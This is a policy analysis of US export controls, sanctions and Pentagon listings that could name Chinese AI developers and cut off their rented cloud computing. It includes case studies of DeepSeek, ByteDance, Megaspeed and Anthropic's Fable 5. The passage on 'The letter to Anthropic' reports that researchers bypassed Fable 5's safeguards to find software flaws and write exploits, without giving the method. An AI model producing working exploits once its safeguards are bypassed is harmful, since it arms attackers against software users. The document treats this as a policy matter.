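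**Frontier AI capability in itself** fits the test least well. BIS would name a company because its models are among the best, regardless of who uses them. When BIS listed 80 entities in March 2025, including some developers of advanced AI, it still gave a military reason. Macao News reported that BIS said it wanted to restrict China's ability to acquire high-performance computing for military applications. BIS could probably list companies without a military reason, since "national security" is a broad term, but it would then need another way to choose them, such as how much computing they use for training.

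### What the evidence looks like

The most useful public evidence is the award notice, which a Chinese government or military buyer publishes after choosing a supplier. The notice names the winner and the project, and often gives the price. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* used bid records to identify Nvidia partners that had supplied universities, companies and laboratories on the Entity List, and had also supplied buyers whose names the records concealed.

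Patents show what an organisation can do, but not who it works for. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences holds patents on drone clustering and air-combat algorithms, which alone would only suggest that it works for the military. McFaul and colleagues also found that it had won five military AI contracts.

Joint laboratories and cooperation agreements are weaker evidence still. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has agreements with state makers of military aircraft and warships, and Tsinghua University has them with two state missile and space groups. These agreements may lead to weapons research or to very little. Harbin Engineering University, which has deep ties to the defence industry, lists 59 research institutes on its website. McFaul and colleagues mention two of them, an AI laboratory and a joint laboratory with Russia, but neither appears in their contract data.

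Ownership records can be misleading. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in a subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, in 2021, two years after iFlytek was added to the US Entity List. The two companies were now separate on paper, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new owners. Chinese company records are often opaque, and McFaul and colleagues relied largely on what companies say about themselves.

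Almost none of this shows what a customer does with a rented chip. Intelligence or the cloud provider's own records might, but outsiders cannot check either.

### Who supplies the Chinese military with AI

CSET's 2021 report *Harnessed Lightning* found that military-civil fusion was already helping the PLA acquire commercial technology, both from private Chinese companies and from abroad. A year later, CSET's *Silicon Twist* tracked 97 AI chips that the Chinese military had bought. It found that seven Chinese companies had won contracts to supply US-designed AI chips, and that none of them was on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. CSET's researchers compared going after such middlemen to "whack-a-mole". Missing all seven is a poor result for the lists, although the sample is small and the purchases predate the October 2022 chip controls.

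The 2025 study is much larger. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They classified notices using both a Chinese keyword search and a language model, and a human reader reviewed those on which the two methods disagreed. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract. They then counted subsidiaries' contracts towards their parents and examined the 338 organisations that had won two or more.

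| Type of repeat winner | Organisations | Value of contracts with a published price |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million |

The list would differ depending on whether a government wanted to cover most of the money or most of the organisations. Listing only the 40 state-owned enterprises would cover about 63% of the money in the table but only 12% of the organisations. The big state groups are well known, and BIS has already listed some of their research institutes. According to the study, the "vast majority" of the private companies and research institutions in its data are not under US sanctions, though it does not give an exact share.

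The private suppliers are easy to miss. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, including 73 from 2015 to 2017, so an older survey of the defence industry would not list them. They are also small, and 208 of the 214 suppliers with less than $10 million in registered capital are private. They report no state arms maker as a parent, so tracing the subsidiaries of those companies does not find them.

Their connections may be personal instead. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and the company later sold a complete combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force. Other suppliers, such as JOUAV, sell products with obvious civilian uses. Defense One (2025) describes JOUAV drones and software that a fishing boat's crew could use to spot other ships at night.

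Universities pose a similar problem. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, rates Chinese universities by their defence links. It rated East China Normal University "low" risk, yet the university won five military AI contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. Eight of the 51 universities with two or more contracts were missing from the institute's tracker.

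Lists built from reputation missed all these organisations, although the PLA published their names in award notices. An analyst who read new notices every month could keep a far more current list, at least until Beijing stopped publishing the notices or suppliers began to bid under other names.

The data's limits matter more for a cloud control than for a study of the arms industry. The data omit classified purchases and a set of contracts from early 2023. The "AI-related" category also includes drones, virtual-reality equipment, data processing and some hardware. Most of JOUAV's 12 contracts, for example, were for drones and related technology. A company can therefore supply military AI and hardly use a cloud, and nobody knows how much computing these 338 organisations rent.

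Listing a few bidders would also do little to reduce supply. The notices contain 3,789 different bidders, so the PLA could often turn to another one. Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the study, understands why policymakers might give up on picking names. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes him as saying, "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy."

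### Who was renting

Reuters started with the cloud customers. Its reporters read more than 50 tender documents posted on public Chinese databases over about a year. At least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology or cloud services, according to Taipei Times (2024). Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS), which they accessed through Chinese intermediaries.

The 11 entities in Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* were a mixed group. A Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. Tsinghua wanted at least ten such servers. The others included a coal research institute, the operator of an academic database and a vocational college in Fujian. Three of the 11 wanted American AI models, not chips. One of these, a state-backed chip-design centre, said it had spent 600,000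 yuan (about $84,000) on an overseas AWS account to use Anthropic's Claude 3.

Not all of these were completed rentals of restricted chips. Zhejiang Lab, a state research institute, told Reuters that it had dropped its purchase. AWS said the Fujian contract was mostly for skills training and used none of the restricted chips.

Reuters identified only one of the 11 as belonging to an organisation on the Entity List, the University of Science and Technology of China. BIS listed the university in May 2024, after its Suzhou institute had found a supplier. A second, the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had its department of mechanical and energy engineering on BIS's Unverified List, which requires extra checks from those who deal with the department. However, it was the university's computer scientists who rented the server.

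So renting a restricted chip is a poor sign of military purpose. If BIS had listed all 11 customers, it would have cut off a coal institute and a vocational college as well as a university it accused of acquiring US quantum technology that could help the military. Searching tenders also finds only the customers that publish them, which in this case were state-linked bodies. A private company can sign a far larger cloud contract without any public document.

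The PLA has also tried to rent computing power. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 summary of continuing research by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a July 2024 request for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Several of the requests they reviewed were for cloud computing, but most of those involving AI chips were for hardware that the PLA would install on its own premises, which no cloud control would stop.

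### Four candidates

Two grounds, military supply and frontier capability, give nearly opposite answers for the following candidates.

| Candidate | Case on military supply | Case on frontier capability | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Weak | None | What it used the chips for |
| Beijing Magicode, a small defence supplier | Strong | None | Whether it rents much computing |
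| DeepSeek | Strong if US officials are right | Strong | Public proof of its own dealings with the military |
| ByteDance | Weak | Strong | Specific facts about military work |

Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an AWS account that gave it access to A100 and H100 chips through a company called Yunda Technology. These facts give little reason to name the university. The tender did not state the purpose, the rental was lawful, and the sum was small, close to what the Southern University of Science and Technology paid for four months on a single eight-chip server.

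A CNAS fellow wrote in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the case came to light only because journalists combed through procurement documents. That is a good reason to make providers identify their customers, but it doesn't justify listing the university unless BIS can find out what the project was or has other evidence of military research there.

A list of state arms makers would miss companies like **Beijing Magicode**, which won three AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024. It is based in a military-civil fusion industrial park and advertises that several branches of the PLA use its virtual combat simulations for training and war-gaming. McFaul and colleagues mention the US listings of several other suppliers but none for Magicode. The company's own advertising would provide much of the evidence needed to meet the §744.11 test. The effect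 of a cloud listing is much less certain, because cutting Magicode off from rented chips would change almost nothing if it runs its simulations on a few servers of its own.

**DeepSeek** is a harder case because there is plenty of evidence about its models but much less about its conduct. McFaul and Bresnick found an August 2025 request from a PLA unit for a system that would use a DeepSeek model for translation, image comparison and flight-path analysis. Other requests were for DeepSeek models to be used for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, cyberattack training and propaganda. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100 chips to support research with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

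These documents show that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models, but not that DeepSeek supplies them. The company releases its models openly, so a contractor can download one and install it for a military unit without DeepSeek's help. If military use of an open model were enough to name its developer, Alibaba would qualify on the same evidence. BIS might cite a sentence in §744.11 under which an entity can pose a risk through circumstances outside its control, but the example given there is a host government that blocks end-use checks, which is very different from outsiders downloading a published model.

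US officials have accused DeepSeek of willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. If they have evidence, the case that it supplies the military is strong. They seem to have thought so, since the United States came close to listing the company but held back to avoid inflaming relations with Beijing, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

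McFaul and Bresnick also connect the two grounds by reasoning that, since the PLA adopts commercial models, slowing the laboratories that make them should slow the PLA too. This is plausible, but it justifies restricting any laboratory whose models the PLA might adopt, so BIS would no longer be choosing companies for what they have done.

**ByteDance**, the owner of TikTok, is one of the large renters of chips abroad, so listing it could remove more rented computing than listing hundreds of companies like Magicode. But there is little public evidence that it supplies the military. It is not among Reuters' 11 entities, which is unsurprising for a private company. McFaul and Bresnick name DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek among the developers whose models the PLA has requested, and refer to the rest only as "others". To list ByteDance for surveillance, BIS would need facts about its work for police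 or security agencies.

On frontier capability, the facts about ByteDance are specific enough, covering how many chips it rents, where it rents them, and what it trains on them. The dispute would be over whether training a powerful commercial model is contrary to US national security. The November 2026 rule comes close to treating it that way for all companies headquartered in China, but exempts recommender systems such as TikTok's. An Entity List entry for ByteDance would not exempt them unless BIS added an exemption.

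## The legal lists and orders that can name a company

In June 2026 the Pentagon named Alibaba as a Chinese military company, and in November the Commerce Department put one of Alibaba's Singapore subsidiaries, Apex Enterprise Solutions, on the Entity List. The Pentagon's list mainly affects defence contracts, and the Entity List affects supplies of goods, software and technology. Neither listing by itself stops a cloud provider from renting chips to Alibaba. Only some of the government's other legal tools cover services.

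### The Entity List and its footnotes

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury normally decides who goes on the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on the list. Each entry states whether a licence is required for everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) or only for certain items, and how strictly BIS will judge applications. Exporters lose almost all the exceptions that normally let them ship without a licence. The requirement applies whenever the listed company is a party to the transaction, so a seller cannot avoid it by invoicing somebody else.

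Once BIS has the specific facts it needs, a listing usually takes effect on publication, without public consultation, but gathering those facts can take a long time. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in 2024 on suspicion of routing Nvidia chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. BIS listed six Megaspeed companies 17 months later, in November 2026. It listed Apex at the same time, though Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

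BIS can also stop adding names to the list. S&P Global (2026), citing CSIS, reported that by mid-July 2026 BIS had added none since October 2025, its longest pause since 2008.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements* bars the agency from putting a US person on the Entity List. BIS therefore could not have listed Aivres, the Silicon Valley middleman that sold the servers in the INF Tech case, even if it had concerns about Aivres's owners.

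An ordinary listing applies only to items that are already subject to the EAR, which leaves out many goods that foreign companies make abroad. BIS can add a numbered footnote to an entry to bring in some of those goods if their makers relied on certain US technology, software or equipment:

- Footnote 1, which BIS created for the telecommunications company Huawei, allows more lenient treatment of items that can support only 4G or older networks.
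- Footnote 3 marks Russian and Belarusian military users.
- Footnote 4 is for organisations connected with supercomputers and advanced computing.
- Footnote 5 covers chipmaking machines, with allowances for some allied countries that have their own controls.

Footnote 4 matters most to an AI developer because it can stop a factory in Taiwan from making chips the developer designed. It does not stop the developer from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

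### Two rules for military users

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricts military users as a category and names some of them. Under its *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a seller needs a licence if it knows that an item is meant for a Chinese military end user, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. For China, the rule covers only items on a special schedule, while for Russia and Belarus it covers everything subject to the EAR. The rule adds little to the existing controls on AI chips.

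The committee that runs the Entity List also keeps a Military End-User List. Sellers must still judge whether an unlisted buyer in China is a military user. Outside China, the requirement applies only to listed buyers, so a PLA supplier's Singapore office can buy scheduled items without a licence under this rule until the committee lists that office.

The military-intelligence rule covers fewer users but withholds more from them. The Bureau of Industry and Security created it in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The rule's text, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR, again with a presumption of denial. The 2021 measure also restricted what US persons may do for such users, so an American provider that knowingly rents computing to the PLA's Intelligence Bureau needs a licence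 even though it ships nothing. It would not need one to rent computing to a military hospital or an army logistics unit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed changes to both rules and a new control on "military-support" end users. In December 2024, the text of the military rule still had the narrow schedule for China.

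### A licence requirement by letter

BIS can restrict a company without publishing its name, by writing to a supplier that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because the supplier can no longer claim not to have known. BIS may also give the notice orally if it confirms the notice in writing within two working days.

Section 744.11 allows such a notice in three situations:

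1. BIS sees an unacceptable risk that someone has arranged a shipment to get round an Entity List entry.
2. It sees an unacceptable risk that the buyer is a front, agent or shell company for a listed party, or is otherwise helping that party evade the requirement.
3. The buyer meets the test for the Entity List but is not on it yet.

A letter can therefore restrict an unlisted company almost at once, and the committee can add the company to the public list afterwards. BIS does not need formal approval from State, Defense and Energy to send one, as its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS does not have to consult the public either, and that it has already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In August 2022, about six weeks before publishing the general rules, BIS told Nvidia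 that it needed a licence to send A100 and H100 chips there.

A letter binds only the company that receives it. If BIS wrote to one server maker about a suspicious data centre in Johor, another could still fill the order. BIS can write to every likely supplier, but doing so may have little advantage over publishing the name. Secrecy also makes the practice hard to supervise. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

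### The letter to Anthropic

The best-known of these letters went to an American company and did not concern chip rental. On 9 June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and write code that exploited them, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

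On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic maintained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, argued that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable.

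Lutnick based the licence requirement partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and partly on the military-intelligence rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That rule concerns the spy services of China, Russia and a few other countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence even for a Canadian accountant. The law firm knew of no precedent for using the rule to support a worldwide requirement.

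#### Did it cover remote use?

A Fable user sends the model a question over the internet and gets an answer back, while the model stays on the provider's servers. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, the letter covered taking the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreigner inside the United States. Whether using a model from abroad counts as any of these is open to argument.

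Mayer Brown read the letter as treating remote access as a "release" of the model, which contradicts BIS's three opinions on cloud computing. IAPS thought the letter was unclear on this point. Anthropic cut off ordinary users and so must have assumed that the letter covered them, but this is weak evidence that it did. A company facing criminal penalties and a 90-minute deadline would probably switch off access even if its lawyers had doubts.

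The strongest objection to treating use as a release is that the user never sees the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code can count as an export, but giving them the finished program does not, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it. But a rival can ask a model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and Commerce could argue that this lets the technology escape through use alone.

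Rozenshtein distinguishes the model's weights from its answers. The weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but controlling them would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. An individual answer might count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for a cyberattack. That would support a control on dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

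These theories give less support to a control on rented chips. A model user at least receives something the provider's technology produced, whereas a chip renter runs its own program on its own data, keeps the results, and learns nothing about how to design or make the chip. Even if a court accepted that using Fable released Anthropic's technology, BIS would need another argument to show that renting an H100 released Nvidia's technology.

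#### What became of it

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

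Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal a week later restored access for Anthropic's customers but did not settle whether remote use is an export. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

To restrict a named user, BIS would be safer writing to the companies that sell chips. It could tell Nvidia and the main server makers that they need a licence for shipments to a particular data centre because it serves a particular Chinese institute. Chips are goods, so BIS would not have to defend a theory about remote access. But the data centre could keep renting out the chips it already had.

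### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon's Section 1260H list, named after a section of the defence authorisation act for 2021, has 188 entries. Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree were added on 8 June 2026. To list a company, the Pentagon must determine that it qualifies as a Chinese military company, engages in commercial services, manufacturing or exporting, and operates directly or indirectly in the United States, according to the notice quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Expands Chinese Military Company List* (2026). The last condition makes the list a poor way to name the military's own institutes, most of which do no business in the United States.

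A 1260H listing does not prohibit anyone from selling the company chips or renting it computing. The original law attached no immediate penalty at all. Congress has since added some:

- The Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies from 30 June 2026, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*.
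- The Pentagon may not hire contractors whose lobbyists also work for listed companies, as WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains.
- Recipients of federal money face limits on buying biotechnology equipment and services from listed companies.

The list can also lead to other restrictions. Holland & Knight (2026) warn that doing business with a listed company may carry risks under BIS's military end-user rule, presumably because a seller would find it harder to deny knowing about military links. The firm also expects a listing to make the Treasury more likely to add the company to its list of Chinese military-industrial companies, which bars Americans from investing in their securities. The president must now report to Congress every two years on whether any 1260H company belongs on the Treasury's list, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of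 Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026).

Even this mild listing led companies to sue the Pentagon. WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for hundreds of American drug and life-science companies, sued three days after the June update. Alibaba sued later that month, arguing that its listing had "no basis in fact or law" and was driving away American backers (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). In early July a judge ruled that the Pentagon must give Alibaba a reprieve (Dent, 2026, *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*).

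### Executive Order 13984 and cloud accounts

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. Part of the order concerns customer identification. Another part lets the Commerce Department impose "special measures" that prohibit or put conditions on particular foreign persons' accounts with US providers of infrastructure as a service. Commerce could order Amazon, Microsoft and Google to close a named customer's account, or to keep it open only on certain terms. It could do this whether or not computing time is an export, because the order concerns accounts.

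To use this power against a named person, Commerce must find that the person has a pattern of obtaining American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering them to others who use them that way. This would cover a PLA unit that rents servers to break into foreign networks, but not an institute that trains software to recognise ships in satellite photographs, even if its work helped the Chinese navy. The order also lets Commerce act against a whole foreign jurisdiction, not just named users, if enough people there obtain or resell American cloud services for malicious cyber activity.

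The special measures apply only to American providers, a serious limitation because Chinese developers rent so much of their computing from companies in South-East Asia. Under the order, Commerce must also wait at least 180 days after issuing final rules on customer identification before it imposes a special measure. It published a proposed rule in January 2024 but had not made it final by the middle of 2025.

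### Treasury blocking sanctions

Blocking sanctions restrict a named party the most. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds the party to its list of Specially Designated Nationals. American banks then freeze any of the party's property they hold, and no US person may provide it with money, goods or services without OFAC's permission. The ban also covers any company in which blocked parties together own half or more.

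An American cloud provider would have to cut off a blocked customer whether the customer was renting Blackwell chips or storing spreadsheets. OFAC can fine a provider that did not know it was serving a blocked party, which BIS cannot do under the US-persons control.

Foreign providers have reasons to comply even though they are not US persons. OFAC can penalise a Malaysian company for sending a blocked customer's payment through an American bank, and under many sanctions programmes it can block companies that give such customers material support. A provider that needs dollars, American chips and American lenders will usually give up the customer, but one that is paid in yuan and has nothing in the United States may keep it.

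OFAC's power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest. An executive order defines the conduct that justifies blocking someone, such as hacking, spreading weapons of mass destruction or serious human rights abuse. OFAC must have evidence that the target fits the order's definition, but it can rely on classified material, it gives no warning, and the courts usually defer to it. Training a powerful commercial model is not conduct of this kind, so the president would probably have to issue a new order to block a company for that alone.

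### Why large technology companies usually escape blocking

OFAC has mostly blocked Chinese organisations that few Americans deal with. In 2018 it blocked the Chinese military's Equipment Development Department for buying Russian weapons, and in January 2025 it blocked Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, for its alleged role in hacking. In December 2021 the Treasury instead put SenseTime, a much larger AI company, on the list that restricts only investment, over facial recognition aimed at Uyghurs.

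The main reason for such restraint is the damage to everyone else. If OFAC blocked Alibaba to deprive one division of computing power, American investors could not sell their New York-listed shares without a special licence, American merchants could not use its marketplaces, and its American suppliers could not collect their debts. The government has misjudged such damage before. In September 2019 OFAC blocked a tanker subsidiary of the Chinese shipping group COSCO for carrying Iranian oil. Freight rates jumped around the world, and OFAC lifted the sanctions about four months later.

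Diplomacy also affects listing decisions, as it did when Washington decided against listing DeepSeek. Two weeks after the Pentagon's June update, Beijing announced sanctions on ten American military-related companies. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it. Freezing Alibaba's assets would invite a far stronger response.

The evidence would also have to hold up against a lawsuit from a company with very good lawyers. Alibaba's reprieve shows this risk, but it is a limited guide because courts generally give the president more room in a declared emergency than they give the Pentagon over the 1260H list.

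The Treasury could write a narrower restriction. Harvard Law Review notes that Treasury sanctions on Russia already prohibit certain "cloud-based services". Those restrictions apply to customers in Russia generally and do not freeze their property. In principle, a president could prohibit US persons from supplying advanced computing to a list of named Chinese companies without restricting their shares, shops or bank accounts. That would fit the aim of a named-user control better than any of the existing lists. It would still bind only US persons directly, and without the threat of a freeze, foreign providers would have less reason to comply. The emergency-powers statute also exempts "informational materials", which might protect access to an AI model but seems less likely to protect the rental of a processor.

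### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | Who issues it | What the named party loses | What the issuer must find | How fast it acts | Does it cover cloud services? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS, after a committee decision | The items specified in its entry, unless BIS grants a licence | Specific facts showing conduct against US interests, or a significant risk of it | On publication, though a case can take years | No |
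| Military End-User List | BIS, after a committee decision | Scheduled items, for Chinese users | That it is a military end user | On publication | No |
| Military-intelligence rule | BIS | Everything subject to the EAR | That it is a military intelligence or reconnaissance body | Already in force, if the seller knows | Yes, where a US person knowingly gives support |
| Is-informed letter | BIS | The transactions specified, from the recipient only | Usually an unacceptable risk of diversion or evasion | Within hours | Disputed |
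| 1260H list | The Pentagon | Defence contracts and some federally funded business | That it is a Chinese military company operating in the United States | On publication, with contract bans phased in | No |
| Special measures under Executive Order 13984 | Commerce | Accounts with US cloud providers | A pattern of malicious cyber activity | At least 180 days after final rules | Yes, from US providers |
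| Blocking sanctions | The Treasury | Its US property and all dealings with US persons | Conduct described in a sanctions order or statute | At once | Yes, from US persons |

For a single military institute, the best choice is to combine blocking sanctions with an Entity List entry. The institute has no American shareholders or shoppers, so sanctions would do little wider damage. Blocking stops American cloud companies from serving it, including through a Chinese intermediary, and deters many foreign ones. The Entity List entry adds a licence requirement for US-origin goods sold by foreign companies that have no other dealings with the United States, and footnote 4 can extend the requirement to foreign-made chips. If the institute's work does not fit an existing sanctions order, the Entity List entry can go ahead while the president decides whether to issue a new order.

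A large commercial AI developer is the hardest case. Blocking would do too much harm, a 1260H listing would not affect its computing, and special measures would require evidence of hacking. The most suitable existing powers are an Entity List entry limited to advanced chips and related equipment, combined with letters to chip suppliers about the data centres where the developer rents. Together, these would slow the growth of its rented computing without shutting its shops or video apps, but they would not cut off its access to chips already in place. Cutting off that access quickly would require the services-only sanction described above or a new law on remote access.

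BIS's ordinary powers work much better against a reseller, because a reseller has to keep buying hardware to grow. BIS can send letters to Nvidia and the server makers as soon as it sees an unacceptable risk of evasion, then add the reseller to the Entity List so that every other supplier knows. It can also list an address where several suspect companies operate, even if it does not know all their names. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's own refusal to sell served the purpose of the first letter, but it bound only Nvidia. Other suppliers had no Entity List entry to warn them for another 17 months.

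## Making a listing cover rented computing

A company on the Entity List needs a US licence to buy an Nvidia chip but can usually rent one without a licence, because the listing restricts only the items others send it and BIS treats renting as a service. Even the strictest listing, which requires a licence for every item under the EAR and carries a presumption of denial, does not restrict a cloud provider that sends the company no items.

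### Three companies that carried on after being listed

BIS put iFlytek and the facial-recognition company SenseTime on the Entity List in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that both were still using restricted American chips, by different means.

iFlytek was renting A100s. Two months later, apparently referring to the same reports, CNAS and CSET pointed out that there was no evidence that the cloud provider was outside China. That matters a great deal for what the United States could have done. If the supplier was a Chinese company like AI-Galaxy, with chips it had bought before the ban, no item crossed a border and no American needed to take part.

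SenseTime's employees described buying restricted components through intermediaries. A rule on renting would not have stopped these purchases. SenseTime also runs its own large computing centre in Shanghai and sells capacity to others, so it is a cloud provider as well as a possible customer.

BIS added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, to the list in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Zhipu denied this and has kept releasing models. Its prospectus for a Hong Kong share sale showed purchased computing services as its largest research expense, and in January 2026 it released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. Neither disclosure establishes how much of its other training ran on American chips, or in which country.

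The legal gap is clear, but these three cases are weaker evidence of listed companies exploiting it abroad than they appear. Only iFlytek was reported to be renting American chips, and its provider may well have been Chinese.

In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, a submission to BIS, CSET initially argued that the drawbacks of controlling rented computing would outweigh the benefits, which would be limited while Chinese computing was not far behind the rest of the world's. The argument about benefits is weaker now that Chinese companies rent so much computing abroad.

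In the same consultation, Lennart Heim and Janet Egan (2023) told BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that it could control rented computing more precisely than shipped chips, and they wanted it to use that precision against military modernisation, domestic surveillance and intelligence work. BIS has three ways to do this: restrict the Americans who provide the service, restrict the chips that the data centre needs, or obtain a new power over remote access itself.

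### Restricting the people who provide the service

The US-persons control applies to people and companies, so it can cover renting even though renting involves no export. CSET used flowcharts to work out when the control could stop a cloud provider from serving a Chinese military, security or intelligence user. The first question is whether the provider is a US person. If it is not, the next is whether any US person takes part in the sale, followed by what activity the service supports.

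An American provider is a US person wherever its servers are, so it cannot escape the control by changing its sales staff. In 2023 it needed a licence only if it knew it was supporting military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A separately established foreign subsidiary did not need one even then.

**A French provider in Indonesia**, such as OVHcloud in CSET's example, is not a US person either. The US-persons control does not apply if no American takes part in the sale. An American employee who does take part needs a licence in the same narrow circumstances, for instance if the employee knows that the customer is designing nuclear explosives in China.

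The formal result is the same for a Chinese provider in Beijing. An American working for Baidu's cloud business would need a licence to knowingly serve the Intelligence Bureau of the PLA's Joint Staff Department, but Baidu can easily give that job to someone who isn't American.

None of these answers depends on whether the customer is on the Entity List, because the control depends on what the customer does and what the US person knows about it. BIS could tie the control to the list by publishing a notice that US persons need a licence to provide computing to certain named users. It has issued broad notices of this kind before, as in October 2022, when it told Americans that they needed licences to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Naming the users would also address the control's worst weakness, its dependence on what the provider knows, because a provider could hardly claim not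 to know about a customer whose name BIS had published.

#### The 2022 power and the 2024 proposals

The number of users such a notice could name depends on how Congress amended the statute in December 2022, through the annual defence authorisation act. The statute had let BIS restrict what Americans did for foreign "military intelligence services". Congress changed that phrase to "military, security, or intelligence services".

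The added word "security" extends the power to cover the police, so it fits companies such as iFlytek fairly well. But BIS would have to argue that renting chips to a police supplier supports the police. It could argue this easily if the supplier were training a voice-recognition system for Xinjiang, but less easily if it were training a homework assistant. For Zhipu, BIS would have to connect a general-purpose language model to the armed forces. The power is therefore narrower than BIS's power to list a company.

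In July 2024, BIS proposed two rules that would have used the new power. One would have extended the US-persons control from military intelligence to the armed forces and intelligence services more generally. The other would have covered "foreign-security end users", meaning bodies with powers to arrest, detain or monitor people. Together, the rules would have required an American cloud company to get a licence before knowingly renting computing to a Chinese army logistics unit or a provincial police force. The proposals described categories of users, but BIS could also have published the names of users in them.

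BIS had finalised neither rule by mid-2025. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, published by the law firm Freshfields in July 2026, gives no sign of a change since then. It mentions only that Americans may need a licence to support "certain activities".

Finishing the 2024 rules would be the quickest way to stop Amazon, Microsoft or Google from serving a listed military institute, because BIS can do it without a new law. It would do much less in South-East Asia, where non-US companies own many of the data centres. Export Compliance Daily reported that the researchers who made the flowcharts thought using the EAR as they stood to control cloud services was "fraught with potential loopholes", and non-US ownership of data centres is the largest of these.

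### Attaching the restriction to the chip

BIS can instead control the supply of American chips to the data centre, which a foreign provider needs even if it employs no Americans.

For a named user, the control would work like this:

1. BIS requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will rent computing to a party on the Entity List.
2. Nvidia or the server maker asks the data centre about its customers and gets a written undertaking that it will not serve listed parties.
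3. The data centre checks each new customer against the list.
4. If it later takes on a listed customer, it has changed what the chips are for. The EAR can treat such a change as a transfer that needs its own licence, even though the chips have not moved.

If a sale needs an individual licence, BIS can do this by attaching detailed conditions to that licence. It can also use a general end-use control, which creates the licence requirement itself.

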